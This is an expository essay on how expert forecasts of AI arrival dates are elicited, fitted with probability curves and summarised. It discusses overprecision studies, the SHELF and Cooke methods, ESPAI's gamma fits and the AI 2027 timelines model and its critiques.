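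In the raw answers, about 840 people gave a probability that HLMI would arrive within 20 years. The average was 35%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. That spread implies a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points, which gives the average a 95% sampling range of only about 33% to 37%. A reader who mistook this sampling range for the range of expert opinion would think that researchers nearly agree.

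Part of the spread in Adamczewski's chart, as he points out, comes from the differences in framing rather than from disagreement.

The error band of a fitted trend is the easiest to mistake for a forecaster's own uncertainty, since it often comes as a range of dates. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every 6 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 7 months for the doubling time, and some threshold is six doublings away. Multiplying gives a range of 2.5 to 3.5 years. This range reflects noise in the past data, but not the chance that the trend will change or that the threshold is the wrong one. The wait would be 1.5 years if the doubling time fell to 3 months, and 6 years if it rose to 12 months. A forecaster who considers either change plausible needs a much wider range.

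### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Even a correctly labeled range can be too narrow and contain the truth less often than it should. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, call this overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. In the experiments they review, people's 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile contain the correct answer less than half the time. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, given how much people knew.

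One explanation is that people pay little attention to the percentage. In five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005, *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*) found that the width of people's intervals hardly changed with the confidence level they were asked for. People who had just given a "90%" interval might say they were 50% confident in it or less, and the share of intervals that contained the true value was lower still. Intervals that hardly change with the percentage will look far better calibrated at 50% than at 90%, as they did in these experiments.

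For *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen (2014) paid 62 software developers their normal fees to estimate the hours needed to build a system that recommends running shoes. Half gave a minimum and maximum with 98% confidence, and the other half did so with 80% confidence. The median limits were 110 and 210 hours in the 98% group, and 112 and 176 hours in the 80% group. The median ratio of interval width to the developer's best estimate was 0.44 in the 98% group and 0.40 in the 80% group. Records of real projects suggested that the 98% intervals should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% intervals. Jørgensen therefore doubts that overconfidence is the right name for the problem, because the developers seem to have had no method for telling 98% from 80%.

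If people choose a range before they think about the percentage, the questions may as well be asked in that order. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then for their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. Analysts can then rescale the answers to a common percentage. If the expert in the running example gave 2 and 18 years as realistic limits but was only 60% confident in them, the 80% interval would be about 1.1 to 32 years, assuming a lognormal distribution.

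Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried this on 45 epidemiologists and public health experts and 34 ecologists and biologists, who predicted disease rates and populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, which is much better than usual but still too low. The 95% interval for the advantage over a procedure that fixes the percentage in advance runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

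Another approach is to ask for each bound separately. For an AI forecast, the expert first gives a date that the event has a 90% chance of coming after, and then a later date that it has a 90% chance of coming before. The event then has an 80% chance of falling between the two dates. Soll and Klayman found that separate questions gave better results than a single request for an 80% range. A post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote gives the hit rates as 57% for separate questions and 39% for a single request. Thinking about each end separately may bring more evidence to mind, but 57% is still far below the intended 80%.

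### Giving every outcome a probability

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, made people consider every possible answer by dividing the whole range of outcomes into bins and asking for the probability of each, with the total forced to equal 100%. For an AI date, the bins might be "before 2030", "2030 to 2034" and so on, ending with "after 2100" and "never". The researchers then calculated a 90% interval from these probabilities and compared it with intervals people stated directly.

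| Experiment by Haran and colleagues | Hit rate of stated 90% intervals | Hit rate of 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead (103 people) | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead (116 people) | 29% | 74% |
| Year in which US presidents were first elected (334 people) | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, participants also gave the two bounds separately, and those intervals contained the true temperature 74% of the time, no more often than the single range. The bins didn't make people better at guessing the temperature itself, since the midpoints of their intervals were no closer to it. In the experiment on presidents, people who had used bins for half of the questions then gave wider conventional intervals, averaging 21 years instead of 16. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the bins had changed how people thought.

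Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected a simpler cause. Someone who sees nine bins may feel obliged to put a few per cent in most of them, including outcomes they consider impossible. This widens the calculated interval without making the person any less certain. To test this, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants first gave a best guess, such as the number of points a team would score in an American football game. Only some of them then filled in bins. Afterwards, all participants rated their confidence in the guess and estimated the chance that it was nearly right, and in some studies they could bet on it.

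Across ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons found that filling in the bins usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference, although they had expected to confirm the earlier result. Spreading probability around a favourite answer seems to strengthen people's belief in it. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the carry-over to later intervals. In one study, the width of a person's stated interval was almost unrelated to their willingness to bet on their guess (a correlation of −0.05).

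The two sets of findings are compatible. Haran and colleagues showed that intervals from bins contain the truth more often, which is what a reader of a forecast needs. Hu and Simmons showed that the forecaster may be just as confident as before, so the extra width could come partly from the layout of the form. The Washington experiment supports this suspicion, because the width of the intervals depended on the number of bins and the range they covered. A survey about AI dates has no natural last bin, so organisers could get different forecasts from the same people by ending the bins at 2060 or at 2200. Trying two layouts on separate groups would show how large the effect is.

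Mandelkern questions whether narrow intervals show overconfidence at all. When people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer, they are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When people give intervals instead, researchers almost never find underconfidence. Something about producing an interval therefore seems to make it too narrow, whatever the person believes. One way around this is to avoid asking people for endpoints. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that has people make a series of choices and builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, one of them on forecasting, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that ask for estimates directly.

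### Structured protocols

Organisations that rely on expert judgement, such as drug companies and regulators, often use a full protocol instead of a single question. One of the best known is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed. A facilitator leads a small group of experts through roughly these steps:

1. The group agrees on an exact definition of the quantity and reviews a dossier of the evidence.
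2. The experts practise on a quantity whose value the facilitator knows.
3. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows the curves to the group, and the experts explain why they differ.
5. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.
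6. The facilitator fits a final curve and reads out some of its consequences, and the group changes the curve if it doesn't accept them.

The last step would catch most coverage errors. If the facilitator told the expert in the running example that the curve gave a 1 in 2,800 chance of a wait of over 40 years, the expert would probably object, and they would discover that one of them had meant an 80% interval and the other a 95% interval. ESPAI has no such step. Its respondents typed numbers into boxes and, as Adamczewski notes, never saw the curves that the analysts fitted to their answers. A survey of thousands can't provide a facilitator for everyone, but its software could show each respondent the curve with a question about whether it looks right.

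SHELF doesn't check whether the experts are any good at giving ranges. The method of the mathematician Roger Cooke does. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers a set of "seed" questions to which the analyst knows, or will soon know, the answers. For each one the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four regions, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If sᵢ is the proportion that actually fell into region i and pᵢ the proportion that should have, Cooke measures the mismatch by

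I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

With N seed questions, 2NI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. On 20 questions, an expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four regions has a perfect score of 1. If an expert has 5 in each region, their 90% intervals missed half of the true values, so I = 0.51, 2NI = 20.4 and the score is about 0.0001.

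An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. If 0, 10, 10 and 0 true values fall in the four regions, the calibration score is still about 0.24. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a second score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions, and weights the experts by the product.

Benchmark scores and company revenues would make convenient seed questions for AI, since the answers arrive within a year or so, but it is doubtful that skill at these questions carries over to forecasts of AGI. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Weighting forecasters by their scores on such questions would therefore have done little to settle which group to believe about HLMI.

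### How AI forecasters' ranges have held up

Forecasters rarely publish a range, the probability they assign to it and the eventual outcome together. Todd comes closest to doing so. By his count, the outcomes of three of his LEAP forecasts fell inside his intervals and two fell outside, and in both misses AI improved much faster than he had predicted. He had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

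Two misses in five would be unsurprising for 50% intervals. If the questions were independent, a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least two in five about 26% of the time, and one with 90% intervals about 8% of the time. Todd doesn't state what percentage his intervals were meant to cover, so we can't tell from his record whether they were too narrow. Two of his three successes were also provisional, because they concerned the end of 2026 and he was writing in October. One of them, his forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue, may turn out too high.

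A hit rate that is too low can have two causes, so the direction of the misses matters as much as their number. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. If the intervals are centred correctly but too narrow, about 20% of outcomes will come before them and 20% after. If they are wide enough but centred one standard deviation too late, about 39% of outcomes will come before them and only 1% after. In the running example, correcting the width would change the range from 2–18 years to about 1.1–32 years and leave the median at 6, while correcting the centre would change the range to about 0.8–7.6 years and the median to 2.5.

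Widening the range does not always fix a forecast. Todd reports that the median estimate in ESPAI's December 2024 round was that AI would not solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054, and that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If a lognormal with a median of 2054 had an 80% interval just wide enough to include October 2026, the interval would extend to around the year 2500. That is too wide to be useful, so the sensible correction is to move the median.

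For 2025 the evidence of a late centre is weaker. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey with what happened:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
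| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the six measures of progress came out above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If the medians were unbiased and the questions independent, at least five of six would do so about 11% of the time. These figures don't show whether the forecasters' ranges were wide enough, because a range can include the outcome even when the median is far from it. The forecasters also expected HLMI much sooner than most people do, so other groups may have underestimated progress by more. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that they had passed $100 billion by July.

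Todd attributes his errors to both the centre and the width of his forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last or the older, slower trend would return, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. A median there is defensible when both outcomes are plausible, but the range should extend at least as far as each trend would lead. On FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, his range didn't include the actual results. He adds that he gave too little weight to a further acceleration and misjudged the scale, since on a steady trend a benchmark score may go from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%. A range of "plus or minus five points" around a low score is therefore likely to be too narrow at the top.

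Nearly all these questions also depend on the general pace of AI progress. If progress is faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all tend to be too low, even for someone whose ranges are right over the long run. Five misses in the same direction within 18 months may therefore be little more than one surprise. To tell whether their centres or their widths are wrong, forecasters need to record the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for every question and count the misses on each side separately, over periods when progress sped up and periods when it slowed down.

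## Choosing the curve and its tails

The forecaster in the running example has given only three numbers, which leave many other probabilities open. With 50% by year 6 and 90% by year 18, the chance of arrival within 10 years could be anything from 50% to 90%, and the chance of a wait of more than 100 years could be anything from zero to 10%. To get a single figure for either, someone has to draw a curve through the points, and the curve's formula determines the probabilities the forecaster didn't give. Most people pick a formula because they know it or because their software offers it. The curve then gives a precise probability for a wait of more than 100 years, even if the forecaster has never thought about such a wait.

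The choice of curve usually does little harm between the stated points, because the points on either side constrain the curve. A lognormal through the three points gives a 72% chance of arrival within 10 years, and a log-logistic, which looks similar but has a heavier tail, gives 74%. Past year 18, only the formula determines the curve's shape.

### Which curve suits which wait

A normal distribution is the right curve for a sum of many small, independent amounts, such as the total hours in a project with several hundred separate tasks. It is a poor fit for waiting times because it extends equally far in both directions. A normal curve with the running example's median and 90% date gives a 26% chance that the capability has already arrived.

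Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, just as adding them tends to produce a normal one. AI forecasts partly fit this pattern, because the time remaining is the work left divided by the speed of progress, and each of those may be a product of several uncertain factors.

A gamma distribution describes the total wait for several steps that must happen one after another, each with the same constant chance per year. If AGI needed three more breakthroughs of equal difficulty, and nobody could start on one before finishing the last, a gamma with k = 3 would be the natural choice.

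Engineers use the Weibull distribution for parts that wear out. In a Weibull, the chance that the event happens in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet, rises or falls as a power of the time elapsed.

In a log-logistic distribution, the odds that the event has happened grow as a power of the time elapsed. If the waiting time follows a Weibull distribution with an unknown rate, averaging over an exponential distribution for that rate gives a log-logistic, and the slow rates produce its heavy tail. Uncertainty about the rate of progress is therefore a reason to expect a heavier tail than any single rate would produce.

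The density of a Pareto distribution jumps from zero to its peak at a minimum date, then falls as a power of time. This shape makes it unsuitable for the early years of an AI forecast, but a forecaster can attach it to another curve as a tail.

The table runs roughly from the thinnest tail to the heaviest. Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve.

| Family | Chance of still waiting after t years | How the tail falls |
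|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ) | Fastest, roughly as e^(−t²/2σ²) |
| Weibull | e^(−(t/λ)^k) | Faster than an exponential if k is above 1, slower if below |
| Gamma | Roughly proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) at late dates | Nearly exponential |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | Slower than an exponential, faster than any power of t |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/α)^β) | Each doubling of t divides it by about 2^β |
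| Pareto | (m/t)^a, for t above the minimum m | Each doubling of t divides it by exactly 2^a |

One respondent in the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family* recommends the lognormal as a first guess for AGI timelines but considers its tails too small at both ends, and offers the log-logistic and the multi-step gamma among the alternatives. The respondent guesses that the best possible forecast, built up from hardware, economics and algorithms, would beat any simple family by only one or two bits of logarithmic score, which corresponds to giving two to four times as much probability to what actually happens. If the guess is right, the choice of family matters little on average, but it still matters in the rare case where the wait turns out to be very long and a thin-tailed curve had all but ruled that out.

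### Three curves for one forecast

The log-logistic fits the running example exactly. Its odds of arrival by year t are (t/α)^β. At the median the odds are 1 to 1, so α = 6. At year 18 they are 9 to 1, so 3^β = 9 and β = 2. At year 2 the formula then gives odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, as the forecaster said. The chance of still waiting after t years is

36 / (36 + t²).

The lognormal, with μ = ln 6 and σ = 0.857, passes through the same three points.

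A Weibull distribution has two parameters, so in general it can match only two of the points. If an analyst chooses the 10% and 50% dates, at 2 and 6 years, then (2/λ)^k must equal −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and (6/λ)^k must equal ln 2, or 0.693. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 3^k = 6.58, so k ≈ 1.71 and λ ≈ 7.4 years.

| | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 1 year | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
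| Arrival within 10 years | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| A wait of more than 18 years | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| More than 20 years | 8.0% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| More than 40 years | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1 in 60 million |
| More than 100 years | 0.05% | 0.36% | Effectively zero |

When fitted to the forecaster's 10% and 50% dates, the Weibull gives a 1% chance of waiting more than 18 years, while the forecaster gave 10%. An analyst would notice the mismatch only because the forecaster also gave a 90% date. Without it, the Weibull would have looked as good as the other two curves. Fitting it to the 50% and 90% dates instead raises the chance of waiting more than 20 years to about 8%, but it also raises the chance of arrival within 2 years from 10% to 19%.

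The lognormal and the log-logistic both match everything the forecaster said, yet their tail probabilities differ by a factor of seven at 100 years and about forty at 200. Either curve works for a decision about the next decade, but the answer to any question about the next century depends on which one was picked.

### ESPAI's gamma curves

ESPAI's analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers and had the same difficulty as with the Weibull. Each respondent had answered three questions about a milestone, but a gamma has only two parameters, so it can match two answers exactly but seldom all three. The analysts needed some kind of curve to combine respondents who gave dates with those who gave probabilities. They also needed one to compare "within 20 years" across survey rounds, since the 20 years start from a different date each time. But Adamczewski says the earlier analyses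 never justified the gamma, and knows of no strong argument for any other family either.

When a curve can't meet all three points, the fitting rule decides which one it misses. The analysts minimised the squared error,

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability the respondent stated and qᵢ the probability on the curve. Under this rule a gap of ten percentage points costs the same wherever it occurs. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, and the fitted gamma gave it more than 99.98%. Squared error treats that as no worse than turning 50% into 60%. In terms of odds, though, 9 to 1 had become about 7,000 to 1, a 777-fold change. The respondent had allowed a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait, and the fit removed nearly all of it.

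Adamczewski ranked the fits from best to worst. The median fit was acceptable. In roughly the worst 15%, the gamma tended to match two answers closely and fit the third poorly, and the third was always a tail answer (the 10% or the 90%).

His remedy is to minimise the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

Log loss heavily penalises a curve for coming close to certainty when the respondent didn't. Its penalty for turning 90% into 99.98% is about 27 times its penalty for turning 50% into 60%. With log loss, the gamma no longer fits two points at the expense of an outer one. Adamczewski himself prefers flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly. Their formulas are proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.

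The survey's main result, the combined forecast, barely moved when Adamczewski recalculated it with log loss, with Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, and with his exact-fit curves. He suggests this is because most of the individual fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Averaging makes it less surprising. Turning 90% into 99.98% moves one person's curve by ten percentage points at one date. If 15% of respondents had errors of that size, all in the same direction and at the same date, the average would move by 1.5 points, and respondents disagree with each other by many times that amount.

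The published ESPAI curve is therefore still reliable despite the criticism, at least over the dates people usually quote. The individual curves are less reliable. Anyone who used them to count how many researchers allow for a very late arrival would misclassify the very researchers who said they do.

A curve that fits fairly well can still have an unreasonable tail. Fitting a gamma distribution to the running example by least squares gives about 13%, 48% and 93% at years 2, 6 and 18, which many analysts would accept. But the same curve puts the probability of a wait longer than 100 years below one in ten million.

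### The curves inside AI 2027's timelines model

A curve can also enter a forecast much earlier, as an assumption about how AI improves. The scenario *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, came with a simulation model. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the model to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods started from METR's measure of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success, which was 15 minutes at the time. They then estimated how long the tasks would have to become for an AI to be a superhuman coder, and how quickly that length was doubling.

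The two forecasters gave most of the uncertain inputs an 80% interval, and the simulation drew values from a lognormal with that interval. The interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, with a median of 4.5. Lifland's interval for the required task length was one month to 1,200 years, with a median of 10 years. A lognormal that wide also gives a 1% chance that the requirement exceeds about 60,000 years of human work, and Lifland probably had no view about tasks that long.

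In this case, however, another curve largely cut the tail off. Lifland gave a 45% chance to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and another 45% to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% went to slowing growth.) If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

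t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months.

With d = 0.9, the total never exceeds ten times t₁, however many doublings there are. The next table uses the median doubling time of 4.5 months and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year. It leaves out the model's further adjustments, such as AI speeding up its own development.

| Task length required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
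|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 60,000 years | 29 | 130 months | 43 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal criticized the accelerating curve because it reaches infinity after t₁/(1 − d) months regardless of its starting point. If AI could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work today instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach infinity in 45 months. titotal also thought the arguments for this curve were weak, and showed that past data did little to narrow the forecast. Two accelerating curves with three parameters each fitted METR's past measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity while the other was still at tasks of a few months. The accelerating version of the model also matched the past badly when titotal ran it backwards from 2025.

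The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, disputes most of this but concedes several errors. It argues that anyone who lowers the starting point to nanoseconds should also lengthen the doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a good answer, because if the curve is extended back about 36 doublings, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes 16 years and the curve reaches infinity after about 163 years. But it does not change the 45 months for the inputs that the forecasters actually used.

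The argument for a limit of this kind rests on the definition of the time horizon. An AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task people can do, however long, has an infinite 80% time horizon. If such an AI is ever built, the time horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. The AI Futures Project adds that long tasks draw on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year task should need little more skill to handle a 2,000-year one. It now thinks accelerating growth deserved a probability above 45%.

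This argument supports eventual acceleration, but doesn't show when it starts or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate the strength from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers would imply. He got a d of about 0.93 by comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 64 months with a constant d of 0.93, and in 15 months with 0.7. He concluded that the formula accelerates too much at short task lengths relative to long ones, but kept it because he found no better formula that was similarly simple. So even if one accepts the argument for acceleration, titotal's complaint that the shape was a choice rather than a finding still stands.

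The poor match with the past came mostly from a programming error. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway there, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections, prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, or in a few cases made on the group's own initiative, moved the median on Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The accelerating curve then matched past data much better, which the group attributes largely to luck, since nobody had tested it before publication.

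### Uncertain doubling times

A forum commenter objected to the model's use of lognormals, arguing that they exaggerate the chance of extremely short doubling times. In the model's more complex method, the doubling time at a later stage had an 80% interval of half a month to 18 months. The commenter proposed using an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance. This is another right-skewed curve, which describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a threshold.

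For the narrower interval of 2.5 to 9 months, Lifland compared the two curves and they looked very similar. The commenter then agreed that only the wide interval was a problem. Working out both curves for that interval gives the following:

| Doubling time with the wide interval | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 3 days | 0.75% | 0.03% |
| Chance of less than half a month | 10% | 12% |
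| Median | 3 months | 2.1 months |

The commenter was right about the extreme end, where the lognormal gives more than 20 times as much probability as the replacement. But the replacement has a shorter median and a slightly higher chance of a doubling time below half a month, so it would not by itself have made the forecast later. The commenter's better point was about the width of the interval. The lognormal's most likely value is under two weeks, while its mean is 8 months. If a forecast using this input predicts an early date, that is partly because the forecasters were so uncertain, and not only because of how fast they thought AI was improving. They could have addressed this by asking themselves whether they really gave a 10% chance to doublings every two weeks.

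titotal had worked with the median of each input instead of the full simulation, which can also mislead, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. The group checked this and found that it made little difference to the date.

### What the later models changed

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps accelerating growth but lets users switch to exponential or slowing growth. With median inputs, it projects a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did under accelerating growth. Changes to the model's structure contributed more to this delay than new data did. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of the five years came from a smaller boost to research from AI before full automation. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, as did treating computing power for experiments as a limit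 on progress. The last year or so came from new estimates of various inputs.

The growth curve still had a large effect. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, his date for the full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time from the most recent data brought it back to 2030.

By August 2026 the group had listed this dependence among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 and thought that full automation would correspond to about 20. In the simple version, the uplift minus one doubles every 5 months. Going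 from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

Under the old assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, those 21 months would fall to 18, whereas the 73 months in the earlier table fell to 37. The shape of the curve matters much less with four doublings to go instead of sixteen. Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar dates and took this as mildly encouraging. The agreement is only partial evidence, because the methods share the rest of the model.

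### Deriving the shape from assumptions

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) started with a thought experiment rather than a family of distributions. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned only how much effort had since gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI. Each year of research is a "trial" with a constant but unknown chance of success, and each year without AGI makes a low chance more plausible.

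The simplest version is the rule of succession, due to the mathematician Laplace, which treats every possible chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. After 64 failures it gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects this because it implies a 50% chance that AGI would arrive in the very first year of research. He lets the forecaster choose that first-year chance, 1/X, and in his preferred version the probability of no success in n years is

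(X − 1) / (X − 1 + n).

This distribution is a log-logistic with β = 1, evaluated at whole years. Its tail is heavy because the forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is. Someone in 1956 who put the first-year chance at 1 in 300, near the middle of Davidson's range, would have given a 23% chance to a wait of more than a thousand years. After 64 years without success, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%.

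The forecaster must also decide what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if they are percentage increases in total researcher-years, and 15% if they are increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Researchers and computing power were growing quickly, so many trials of the last two kinds would fall in the years just ahead. He also considered versions in which AGI requires several achievements, which lower the probability in the early decades, as a gamma with many steps does.

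Davidson's combined estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI had come, so the estimate was a starting point in 2021 and is of little use as a forecast now. He argues that his inputs, above all the first-year chance, affect the result much more than the choice of distribution family does. That is plausible for a date 16 years ahead, but harder to accept for a wait of a thousand years. His approach has the advantage that someone who finds the tail absurd can trace it to an assumption and dispute that. He also gave a separate initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, so the tail doesn't have to include the chance that it never arrives.

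### Asking about the tail

The simplest way to learn what an expert believes about late dates is to ask, because a curve fitted to their earlier dates can be decades off. In August 2026, Lifland forecast when the leading company would have an AI that it would rather keep than its human software engineers, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. His 10% date was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90% date October 2070. A lognormal curve fitted to the first two dates would put the 90% date at around 2040, thirty years before the one he gave.

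For the running example, an interviewer could ask for the chance that the capability arrives within 1 year, the chance that it takes more than 40 years, and, separately, the chance that it never arrives. Suppose the forecaster rules out "never" and answers 5% for more than 40 years. The lognormal gives 1.3% and the log-logistic 2.2%, so both understate this forecaster's probability of a long wait, although both fitted the original three numbers perfectly.

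The analyst should then fit several curves that match the new answer. One option is to keep the lognormal up to year 18 and attach a different tail that falls from 10% there to 5% at year 40. An exponential tail through those two points gives 0.8% beyond 100 years, and a Pareto tail gives 2.3%. If anyone will use the figure for 100 years, the interviewer has to ask about that date too. Another option is a mixture, because a forecaster who thinks that present methods will either succeed soon or fail completely may have a separate distribution in mind for each case, and no single smooth family will represent both well.

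Next, as in SHELF's last step, the analyst should show the expert what each candidate curve implies in plain statements, such as "this curve gives you a 1 in 45 chance of waiting more than 40 years". An expert who has no opinion between 0.8% and 2.3% should be free to say so, and the analyst should then publish that range instead of choosing a curve.

For the original three numbers, a fair report would give a probability of 72% to 74% for a wait of up to 10 years and about 8% for more than 20 years. For more than 100 years, it would give 0.05% to 0.4% and note that the forecaster never addressed dates that late and that the figures come from two curves the analyst tried.

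## Naming a single date: mean, median or mode

Most people who ask when an AI capability will arrive want one date, and the forecaster in the running example could honestly give the mode (2.9 years), the median (6) or the mean (8.7). The chances of arrival by those dates are about 20%, 50% and 67%, so listeners who don't know which one they heard can't tell whether the capability is more likely to arrive before that date or after it. Comparing one person's mode with another's median can also make a small change of mind look like a large one. Several newspapers did this in January 2026 with the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

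### Three dates from one curve

For a lognormal distribution with parameters μ and σ,

mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

In the running example, μ is 1.792 and σ² is 0.735, so the mode is e^1.057 ≈ 2.9 years and the mean is e^2.159 ≈ 8.7 years.

The mode comes before the median because density measures probability per year. On the logarithmic scale the curve is symmetric around the median, but a step of a given size covers more years at late dates than at early ones, so its probability is spread over more years. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus ln t minus (ln t − μ)²/(2σ²). Its slope with respect to ln t is −1 − (ln t − μ)/σ², which is zero at the mode, where ln t = μ − σ². The mean comes after the median because the capability can arrive decades later than year 6 but at most six years earlier.

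The chance of arrival by the mode is Φ(−σ) and by the mean is Φ(σ/2), so both depend only on the distribution's width. Suppose the forecaster becomes less certain, keeping the median at 6 years but raising σ from 0.857 to 1.2. The 90% date moves from 18 years to about 28, the mode falls from 2.9 years to 1.4, and the mean rises from 8.7 to 12.3. Someone who follows the mode would report that the forecaster now expects AI sooner, while someone who follows the mean would report that the forecaster expects it later.

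The mode and the mean also depend on which curve the analyst picks. The log-logistic, which fits the same three percentiles, has its mode at 3.5 years and its mean at 9.4.

### The best guess depends on the penalty

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) argues that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should say how they will penalise errors or which feature of the distribution they want. Otherwise two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different numbers, and whoever scores them may prefer one for no good reason.

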